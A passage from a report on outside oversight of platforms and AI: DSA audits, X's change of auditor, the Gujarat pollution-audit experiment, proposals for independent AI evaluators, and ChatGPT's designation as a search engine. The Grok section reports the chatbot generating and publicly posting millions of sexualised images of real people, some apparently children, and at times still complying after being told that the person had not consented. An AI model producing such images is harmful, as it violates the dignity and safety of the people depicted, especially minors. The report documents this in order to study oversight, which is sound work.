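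All eight platforms in Annabell's comparison passed on the advertising duty, although their auditors had checked different things. Five checked whether viewers could see the label, and two checked its translations. Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was one video. Seven platforms had a built-in option to declare advertising, while X told users to add a hashtag such as #ad. X's auditor, FTI, recommended a proper label, but X refused, partly because FTI had already given it a positive conclusion. All eight passes may be correct, since the law requires so little here, but they don't show that the eight tools work equally well.

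Auditors did better when they checked the figures that platforms publish about their moderation. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to the company's internal data and got different numbers than Zalando had published in its transparency report. It also found errors in Booking.com's count of government orders. LinkedIn had no complete record of the systems behind its figures, so Deloitte couldn't verify them. FTI found that X had left out the error rates of its automated moderation. Readers would have had little chance of discovering most of these problems without the audits.

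Few auditors compared the transparency reports with the public EU database of moderation decisions. Doing so might have explained why some trusted flaggers found far fewer entries in the database than they expected.

### The auditors' defence

The audit firms had warned about some of these problems. When the Commission consulted them in 2023, they objected that requiring auditors to define their own criteria would make results hard to compare and could weaken auditors' independence. The Commission left the methods open so that good practice could develop. KPMG's *One year of DSA* (2025) attributes the law's limited results partly to vague rules. KPMG also points out that platforms had little time to prepare for the first audits, and that many of their benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to test.

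This is a good defence for the duties on systemic risk, because nobody has established how much political deception a platform may tolerate before its safeguards count as inadequate. Reasonable assurance is a very high standard for such a question. Holznagel would still like auditors to take a position. They would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he thinks this would help settle what the law means.

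The defence is weaker where an auditor only has to count or look. Checking whether a feed setting stays on, or whether 500 test notices receive a reply, doesn't require a settled theory of systemic risk. Inexperience also explains less in the second year, when, in 18% of reports, auditors still reached no conclusion on the main duty to assess risks.

### No known test of AI-generated content

None of these studies, including KPMG's two comparisons, describes an auditor testing how a platform handles AI-generated content. KPMG says that the 2025 reports on systemic risk focused on protecting minors and on the impact of AI, but it mentions no sample, method or result concerning deepfakes. The reports run to hundreds of pages, so one of them may contain such a test that has attracted little notice.

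Part of the reason is that the DSA treats labelling deepfakes as only one possible way to reduce risks, so an auditor would have to examine it as part of a platform's risk management. In 2024, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk-management duties of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of the Commission's investigations. EY's refusal to judge algorithms could also extend to the software that detects AI-generated images.

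An auditor could start by repeating the journalists' labelling tests, then use its access to find out why a label was missing. The platform might have failed to read the file's provenance metadata, or read it and not shown a label. These failures need different remedies, and the journalists could rarely tell them apart from outside.

Solarova and colleagues propose another method that would suit this purpose, in which software imitates users with different ages and interests and records what the platform shows them. They designed it to check for targeted advertising to minors, but auditors could also use it to estimate how often the platform recommends unlabelled deepfakes, to the extent that auditors can recognise them.

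Audits for 2025–26 must also cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation for services that signed it. That gives auditors another reason to examine deceptive AI-generated videos, but only those that count as disinformation.

### X replaces its auditor

The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI tested the duties under investigation anyway. It gave X nine negative conclusions in 2024 and was the only auditor that year to give any on managing systemic risk. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but never produced the assessment.

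FTI also criticised X's treatment of its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had described the policy only as a safeguard. FTI expected it to also consider that leaving the posts up could cause harm.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, saying that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It hired BDO for its next audit. BDO's report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. In the table, "passed" means "positive" or "positive with comments".

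| X's duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse what influences systemic risks, and reduce them | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind its risk assessments | No conclusion | Passed |
| Publish complete reports on its moderation | Negative | Passed |
| Total negative conclusions on single duties | 9 | 0 |

BDO audited X on 75 duties. X passed 51, and BDO reached no conclusion on ten because the Commission was investigating them. For the other 14, BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures, because X said that no relevant case had arisen. The overall opinion was negative only because of the ten duties under investigation, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

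X's statement that no cases had arisen deserved more scrutiny. The 14 duties include taking part in out-of-court disputes, and HateAid filed its two disputes against X during those months. A simple check would have been to ask the certified dispute bodies for their records.

X's switch from FTI to BDO looks like auditor shopping, in which a company replaces a strict auditor with one it expects to be more lenient. BDO was a member of the European Contact Group, which had already published its advice, so X could predict that BDO would reach no conclusion on the risk duties on which FTI had failed X. Albert asks whether this already amounts to "audit capture".

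But there is no direct evidence of why X changed auditors. Companies also do so for ordinary reasons such as price, and some other EU audit rules require it. X may have passed the audit of its moderation reports because it had fixed the gaps that FTI found, or because BDO demanded less. Finding out would require applying the same test to both years' reports. FTI was also not strict about everything. It accepted that X gave researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had preliminarily found that X did not. Strict auditors may also still find clients. AliExpress was the only other service to change auditors between the two rounds, and Zornetta cites a December 2025 audit of AliExpress by FTI.

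Despite the change, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. But X avoided a second year of published criticism of its risk management, because the 2025 audit contains no conclusion on how well X reduces systemic risks, including any from its chatbot Grok.

The Commission could discourage auditor shopping by requiring a new auditor to retest every duty on which the previous one reached a negative conclusion, but the platform would still choose the new auditor. DSA audits can't show how much that choice affects the results, because every service picks and pays its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides a better comparison because it changed both who chose pollution auditors and who paid them.

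## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure the pollution in their smoke and waste water. The auditor visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory picks and pays the auditor, as a platform does under the DSA. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory neither picks nor pays the auditor. The experiment did not involve AI or content moderation, but it is the main causal evidence on this conflict of interest.

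As safeguards, the usual system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory and allowed the regulator to withdraw the firm's certificate for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

### Four changes at 233 factories

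The sample was all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the usual one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund began to pay for accuracy, so the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

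Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the usual system, without telling the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported 93% of soot and dust readings at these factories as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% were above it.

| Result near the end of the second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
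| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

(A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. The reformed system's figures in the first two rows are the usual system's figures minus the estimated effect of the reform.)

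The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. In the paper, almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction also came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit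 barely rose.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every factory in the reformed system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe, or keep the higher fee and skip the measurements.

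The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at factories in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other factories. But the bonus started for all of those auditors at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Auditors in the reformed system had already reported higher pollution in the first year, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect.

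South Korea has tried assigning auditors to companies that still pay them, with mixed results. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement in financial audits when regulators picked the auditor for certain companies. Under a later rule, companies choose their auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that this rule was associated with better reporting. Korean companies attribute the improvement to the prospect of a new auditor rather than the regulator's choice, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but together they give reason to doubt that assignment alone would produce Gujarat's results.

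### From chimneys to deepfakes

Platform audits almost certainly have the same conflict of interest, since a platform can replace an auditor it finds too strict. But auditors in Gujarat passed nearly every factory, while most DSA audits end in a negative opinion, so leniency towards platforms is more likely to show in what auditors leave untested. Random assignment would not fix that if the available firms all followed the same industry advice to skip duties under investigation.

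The re-checks are harder to copy in platform audits. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. But two honest and competent auditors could disagree about whether TikTok has "adequately mitigated" the risk of political deepfakes, just as members of Meta's Oversight Board reached three different conclusions about one deepfake of a councillor. A bonus for matching the second auditor would therefore reward the first for guessing a colleague's opinion.

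Some audit tasks do resemble a pollution reading, however.

| Audit task | How a second team could re-check it |
|---|---|
| Count how many AI-generated test files a platform labels | Upload a matching set and count again |
| Time the platform's replies to notices | Send similar test notices from other accounts |
| Verify the platform's published moderation figures | Recalculate them from the same internal data |
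| Estimate how often moderators wrongly remove AI-made satire | Have other reviewers judge the same posts, allowing for some honest disagreement |
| Decide whether deepfake risks are adequately mitigated | Review the evidence and reasoning, since there is no measurement to repeat |

Suppose an auditor uploads 1,000 files that carry provenance metadata and reports that Instagram labelled 70% of them. A second team uploads 200 similar files the same week and finds labels on 50%. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the auditor would need to explain it. The re-check has to follow quickly because the platform might change its software in between. Both teams should also use accounts that the platform can't recognise as tests. Factories in Gujarat knew audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days.

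No EU rule sets a minimum labelling rate to compare with the 70%. The auditor could still publish the figure and leave the Commission to decide whether it was good enough. The platform's response would then depend on what the Commission was likely to do. In Gujarat, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. That probably explains why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up.

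Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, whereas three accounting firms wrote nearly all of the first DSA reports. Excluding firms that had recently sold other services to the platform might leave only one eligible firm. A platform is much harder to understand than a textile factory, so assignments would have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses.

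### Proposals for AI audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) was an early paper applying the Gujarat findings to AI. It compared 13 American audit schemes, from organic food to nursing homes. Private auditors were always chosen and paid by the company they audited, and regulators chose and paid auditors only when the auditors were public officials. Gujarat's use of private auditors assigned by an outside party was therefore unusual.

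Raji and colleagues recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also proposed an oversight board that could discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They were less sure about requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Inspectors tend to be more lenient at places they have inspected before, but a new auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

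Practice has changed little since then. Most outside audits of algorithms still come from organisations that the audited company pays, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The paper gives its highest grade for independence only when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI systems made of several connected parts. Most had no independent external auditor, though two-thirds of those audits were only concepts or proposals.

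*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent plan. One body would accredit evaluators and review their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, then assign and pay the evaluators. It would check evaluators' competence before comparing their prices, and spread the work among them by rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

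Evaluators would be paid as they completed each stage, with nothing extra for finding more or fewer faults. The accrediting body would review a random sample of their work, make them redo unsupported findings at their own expense, and stop giving new work to those with serious failings. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto. This resembles Gujarat's package, except that the threat of losing future work replaces the accuracy bonus. The plan covers AI systems in general, so regulators would have to adapt it for platforms that host other people's deepfakes. Some of its authors belong to AI evaluation organisations, which could gain work from compulsory, funded evaluations.

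*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends more modest safeguards, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. These would be easier to introduce, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, sets up state accreditation for AI evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, but those audits will cover catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to reveal much about deepfakes.

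Regulators could start by re-checking audits and publishing the results, while still letting platforms choose their auditors. Re-checks alone might not change auditors' incentives much, but they would show how large the problem is. Before the Gujarat experiment, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but they didn't know how unreliable until the re-checks.

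### The price, and who controls the draw

The reform in Gujarat cost roughly $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what better deepfake audits would be worth.

Costs can also rise sharply when auditors are assigned. The average audit fee for listed Korean companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Assigned auditors were not the only cause, since the reforms also included standard audit hours, but companies complained that they had to pay whatever an assigned auditor demanded. Gujarat's flat fee prevented this. Setting a fair flat fee for an audit of Facebook would be much harder, and a fee set too low would encourage auditors to skip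 tests again.

A more serious objection is that whoever assigns the auditors could be captured too. A government could send a hostile auditor to punish a platform over embarrassing deepfakes, or a friendly one to protect a national company. Gujarat removed that discretion in 2015, when it introduced software that assigns auditors at random (J-PAL).

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that extended random assignment to the whole country. However, if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, objects that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. Under a similar rule for platforms, an official could overrule an auditor who found that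 a platform was deleting lawful AI-made satire of the government.

A random draw is only as fair as the list of auditors in it, so anyone who wanted to influence the audits would try to influence accreditation instead. Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules oversee assignments, but their fund administrator would still operate under the accrediting body. They also warn that AI evaluators and AI company staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, and a central fund would not change this. Publishing re-check results for each auditor would help outsiders notice if the accrediting body kept careless auditors on the list or removed accurate ones.

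## Grok's sexualised images and the outside response

X's 2025 audit covered the platform up to 30 June that year. Six months later, huge numbers of X users were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so one company ran the image generator, hosted the pictures and handled the complaints. X restricted the generator within about two weeks, before any regulator had decided whether it had broken the law.

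### From a new feature to two restrictions

Grok has a public account on X, where a user could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and receive the altered picture as a public post. Such requests increased throughout December 2025. X launched a new image-editing feature on 29 December, and two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

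Most of the dates below come from a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Sources differ by a day on when each restriction began.

| Date | X and xAI | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 January | Musk says people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences | |
| 5 January | | AI Forensics publishes the first large count; Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
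| 7 January | | Wired reports more explicit material on Grok's own website |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14–15 January | X says Grok's account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing | California opens an investigation |
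| 22 January | | The New York Times publishes two estimates, both in the millions |
| 26 January | | European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The earliest response came from Grok's own account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot can write such a post without anyone at the company deciding anything, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's staff were doing. X's spokesperson put the responsibility on users, telling TechSpot that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who uploaded it.

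### How outsiders counted the images

Grok posted its pictures in public, so outsiders could count them without X's help. For the first AI Forensics report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images on 2 January that Grok had posted since 25 December, without selecting for any subject. Google's Gemini model estimated whether each picture showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Bouchaud warned that the collection was not exhaustive and drew no general conclusions from it.

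The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the results up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
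|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | About 3 million |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |

The results are closer than they seem. AI Forensics found that 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. Those images of women made up about 43% of all the images, close to the Times' 41%. CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children.

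CCDH's estimate of three million depends far more on its definition than on chance, which could move the estimate by only about 1% in either direction with a random sample of 20,000. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH also did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether people had consented. The three million therefore includes some pictures that nobody objected to, and it can't be read as a count of illegal images.

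The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics used Gemini to flag images of people who looked 18 or younger, which made up about 2% of its 20,000 images. It checked only those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. At that rate, Grok would have made about 7,000 such images in CCDH's period. The two groups covered different days and may have drawn the line differently, but the threefold gap shows how much the estimates depend on judging age from a picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates CCDH's result, which was a central estimate of sexualised images and not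 a minimum number of illegal ones.

Some early estimates were much too low. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites Copyleaks, an AI detection company, which saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. CCDH's later estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, though CCDH did not check for consent.

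### X and its critics

X and xAI did not respond to the Times' requests for comment, and neither appears to have published a rebuttal of the estimates. X's public statements were about its rules. In mid-January it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

X had fought some of these groups before. In 2023 Musk sued CCDH over how it had collected data showing a rise in hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. A month earlier, the United States had banned CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans from entering the country. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, had tried to study AI-made sexual images elsewhere on X, but Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked the research.

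These groups campaign for stricter rules, which is a reason to check their numbers. The Times' count supports the conclusion that Grok posted sexualised images on an enormous scale. X holds the prompts and the original photos, which could settle much of the remaining doubt by showing how often users asked Grok to alter somebody else's picture. AI Forensics gathered partial evidence from public posts. It found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster, though only about a quarter of all mentions asked for an image.

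### Why notices could not keep up

In ordinary moderation, a platform receives content from millions of people and can't control what they make. It reviews items one at a time, after a notice or a warning from its software. Here, a single system, Grok, made all the images. Reporting 1.8 million sexualised images, the Times' figure, would have taken 90,000 notices at 20 links each, the limit one trusted flagger encountered at Meta. Hash lists, which identify known images, would have helped little against newly generated ones.

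Removal was slow even for images of children. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 that CCDH found were still public on 15 January, at least a week after Grok posted them.

Changing the generator worked much faster. Verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the first restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10%. If verified users kept making as many images as before and few others subscribed, these two shifts together would have cut the number of minimal-attire images by more than 95%.

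X could have done more and acted sooner. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, and concluded that blocking key phrases could quickly have reduced the misuse. People would have found other wordings, and a crude filter would also have refused users who wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit. But users had not needed tricks to get past Grok's safeguards. AI Forensics argues that this made the misuse foreseeable, which weakens X's case for blaming users alone. X can punish a user for requesting an illegal image only after Grok has made it.

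The restrictions also applied only to Grok's public account on X, so people could still make sexual images in private on its separate app and website. Nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* and found that it still complied with some requests, even after they warned that the person had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June Wired found Grok still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and that xAI removed the links it was shown. Nobody outside the company can count the private images the way the Times counted the public ones.

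### Grok in X's risk reports and audit

The DSA required X to look for such risks in advance. In its third yearly risk assessment, covering July 2024 to June 2025, X (2025) wrote that all products go through safety checks before launch and described a process for identifying features likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks. AI Forensics found that X recognised generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three yearly reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

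Grok was already part of X when X wrote these reports, so X could not justify leaving it out by replying that the editing feature did not yet exist. The DSA requires very large services to assess their "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, considers it obvious that generative AI bots are algorithmic systems. Vergnolle likewise concludes that Grok on X is either part of the platform or a related system.

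The law also requires an extra assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X carried out and submitted one for Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This duty fits the events better than the yearly report, which can come months after a launch. It has had an effect before, when TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this step, as Albert notes.

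The audit did not check any of this, because BDO had left out the duties on systemic risk, where an auditor would have asked why Grok was missing. BDO's report is dated 1 September 2025, so it could not have tested a feature launched in December. The next audit covers the period of these events, but the Commission is now investigating Grok as well, and an auditor that follows the industry's advice on open investigations would skip the subject again.

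### Flaggers and dispute bodies during the events

Trusted flaggers had a small visible part in the response. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and sent suspected illegal material to French regulators and Point de Contact, the French hotline. AI Forensics considered Grok's own website and apps to be outside the DSA at the time. If so, xAI had no duty under Article 22 to prioritise trusted flaggers' notices about them. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

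There appear to be no public figures on how many notices flaggers sent X about Grok's images or how X answered them. Flaggers' annual reports for 2026 will normally appear in 2027. No dispute body seems to have published a ruling on any of the images either. A woman whose report X rejected could have gone to such a body, but it would have had 90 days to decide about one picture, and the surge of images was largely over in two weeks.

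### Investigations still open in December

Ofcom moved quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening its investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have the site blocked.

In February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act generally covers images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the service. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation into both companies. Creating or requesting such intimate images of someone without their consent also became a crime on 6 February.

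In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. X's auditors had not done this in public. Ofcom has not said what its researchers found about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when last updated on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had issued no provisional finding.

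The Commission's case was also undecided in early December. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the Commission's decision to investigate prevents national authorities in the EU from enforcing the DSA over the same suspected breaches, so the Irish regulator can't bring a faster DSA case over them. X's €120 million fine of December 2025 was unrelated to Grok.

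Both regulators have to give X a fair hearing, and a court might overturn a rushed decision. But the images of children are the easiest part of the case to judge, and Vergnolle asks what the DSA can achieve on disputed content if the Commission can't enforce it here. She also doubts that Europe needed the new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, more than it needed to enforce existing law. Her criticism is fair for X but less convincing for Grok's own website, where the older rules left a gap.

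### What made X restrict Grok?

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million images appeared a week after the second restriction, and the Commission opened its formal investigation four days after that, too late to explain either restriction. Ofcom's formal investigation and the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia came between the two restrictions, so they can help explain only the second, unless X anticipated them.

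The first restriction followed the French investigation, the AI Forensics report, a week of bad publicity and Ofcom's demand for an explanation. X introduced it on the day of Ofcom's deadline or the day before. That timing suggests X wanted something to tell the regulator, but the Commission's order to keep documents came at the same time, and Wired's report only a day or so earlier. The dates don't establish which of these events prompted the restriction, or how much outside measurement contributed, since Ofcom contacted X on the same day AI Forensics published its figures.

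*Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, attributes the second restriction to "mounting pressure" after Ofcom and California opened investigations. California's investigation probably came too late to matter much. AI Forensics found that the share of revealing images had dropped by 13–14 January, so X had apparently begun to change Grok before California acted or just as it did. Ofcom's investigation and the two national blocks fit the timing better.

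X may also have acted for its own reasons. Charging for the feature could bring in subscriptions and save computing costs, and interest may have been fading. Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm cited by Firstpost, found that requests peaked at nearly 200,000 on 2 January. This is well below the Times' average of about 490,000 images a day, so Peryton may have seen only part of the traffic. But on 6 January, X's head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images, but a company with record engagement has little commercial reason to switch off a popular feature unprompted.

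Outside pressure is therefore the most likely explanation, though no single source stands out. Ofcom's influence is much clearer in a smaller matter from the same investigation. The regulator found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, and X fixed the fault immediately when Ofcom told it.

Comparable evidence about the January restrictions, such as messages showing who ordered each change and why, would have to come from inside X. The Commission's order requires X to keep its internal documents on Grok only until the end of 2026, so by then the Commission will have to obtain the documents it needs or extend the order.

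## Outside checks on ChatGPT and other chatbots

Outsiders could count Grok's sexualised images because Grok posted them in public. Most chatbot answers appear in private conversations, so the same mistake about a medicine or an election can reach thousands of people without anyone outside the company noticing. Two kinds of outside check are now starting. EU law will require yearly audits of ChatGPT, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few evaluators work inside their offices. So far, though, journalists have published more thorough tests of everyday answers than auditors or evaluators have.

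### A search engine by law

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Its maker, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this designation (Out-Law News, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Its search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

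The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". ChatGPT can search the web and write a summary with links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued months before the decision that this met the definition, even though ChatGPT writes an answer instead of listing pages.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it doesn't go online, because it answers from what it learned from much of the internet. The EU's Digital Services Act is harder to apply in that case, because a model answering from its training data isn't searching any website, and the Act counts only users who have seen information "indexed and presented" by the service.

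Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT, like Grok, had been part of a social network. The same answer can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the chatbot is part of a social network.

### The checks that come with the label

The DSA text published by the Council of the EU ties each outside check to a type of service.

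| Outside check | Services it covers | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) and yearly audit (Article 37) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| Public archive of ads (Article 39) | Very large platforms and search engines that show ads | Yes, if it shows ads |
| Data for researchers (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| Notices of illegal content (Article 16) | Hosting services | Disputed |
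| Complaints, dispute bodies and trusted flaggers (Articles 20 to 22) | Online platforms | Not as a search engine |

OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when the duties begin, but its first audit will take longer. For the first group of very large services, the duties began in August 2023 and the audit reports came out about 15 months later. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear around spring 2028.

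Researchers may get useful information sooner. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national coordinator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. A second route gives researchers data already public on a service's interface, but this helps much less with ChatGPT because so little of what it writes is public.

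Ads are an exception, since many people can see the same one. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. It will have to keep a searchable archive showing each ad and who paid for it, which outsiders could search for deepfake investment scams. But when a company removes an ad for suspected illegality, the DSA requires it to leave the ad's content and the advertiser's name out of the archive.

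The main gap affects people harmed by a single answer. An online platform stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, which ChatGPT doesn't do when it answers a question. Suppose it falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal conviction. The applicant can sue, or complain to a data protection authority, but the designation gives her no dispute body to turn to. A trusted flagger who reported the answer for her would have no right to priority.

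OpenAI could offer some of this voluntarily. Article 35 lists suggested ways to reduce risks, including working with trusted flaggers and dispute bodies. The list also applies to search engines, so an auditor could at least ask whether OpenAI had considered these measures.

### What the designation leaves open

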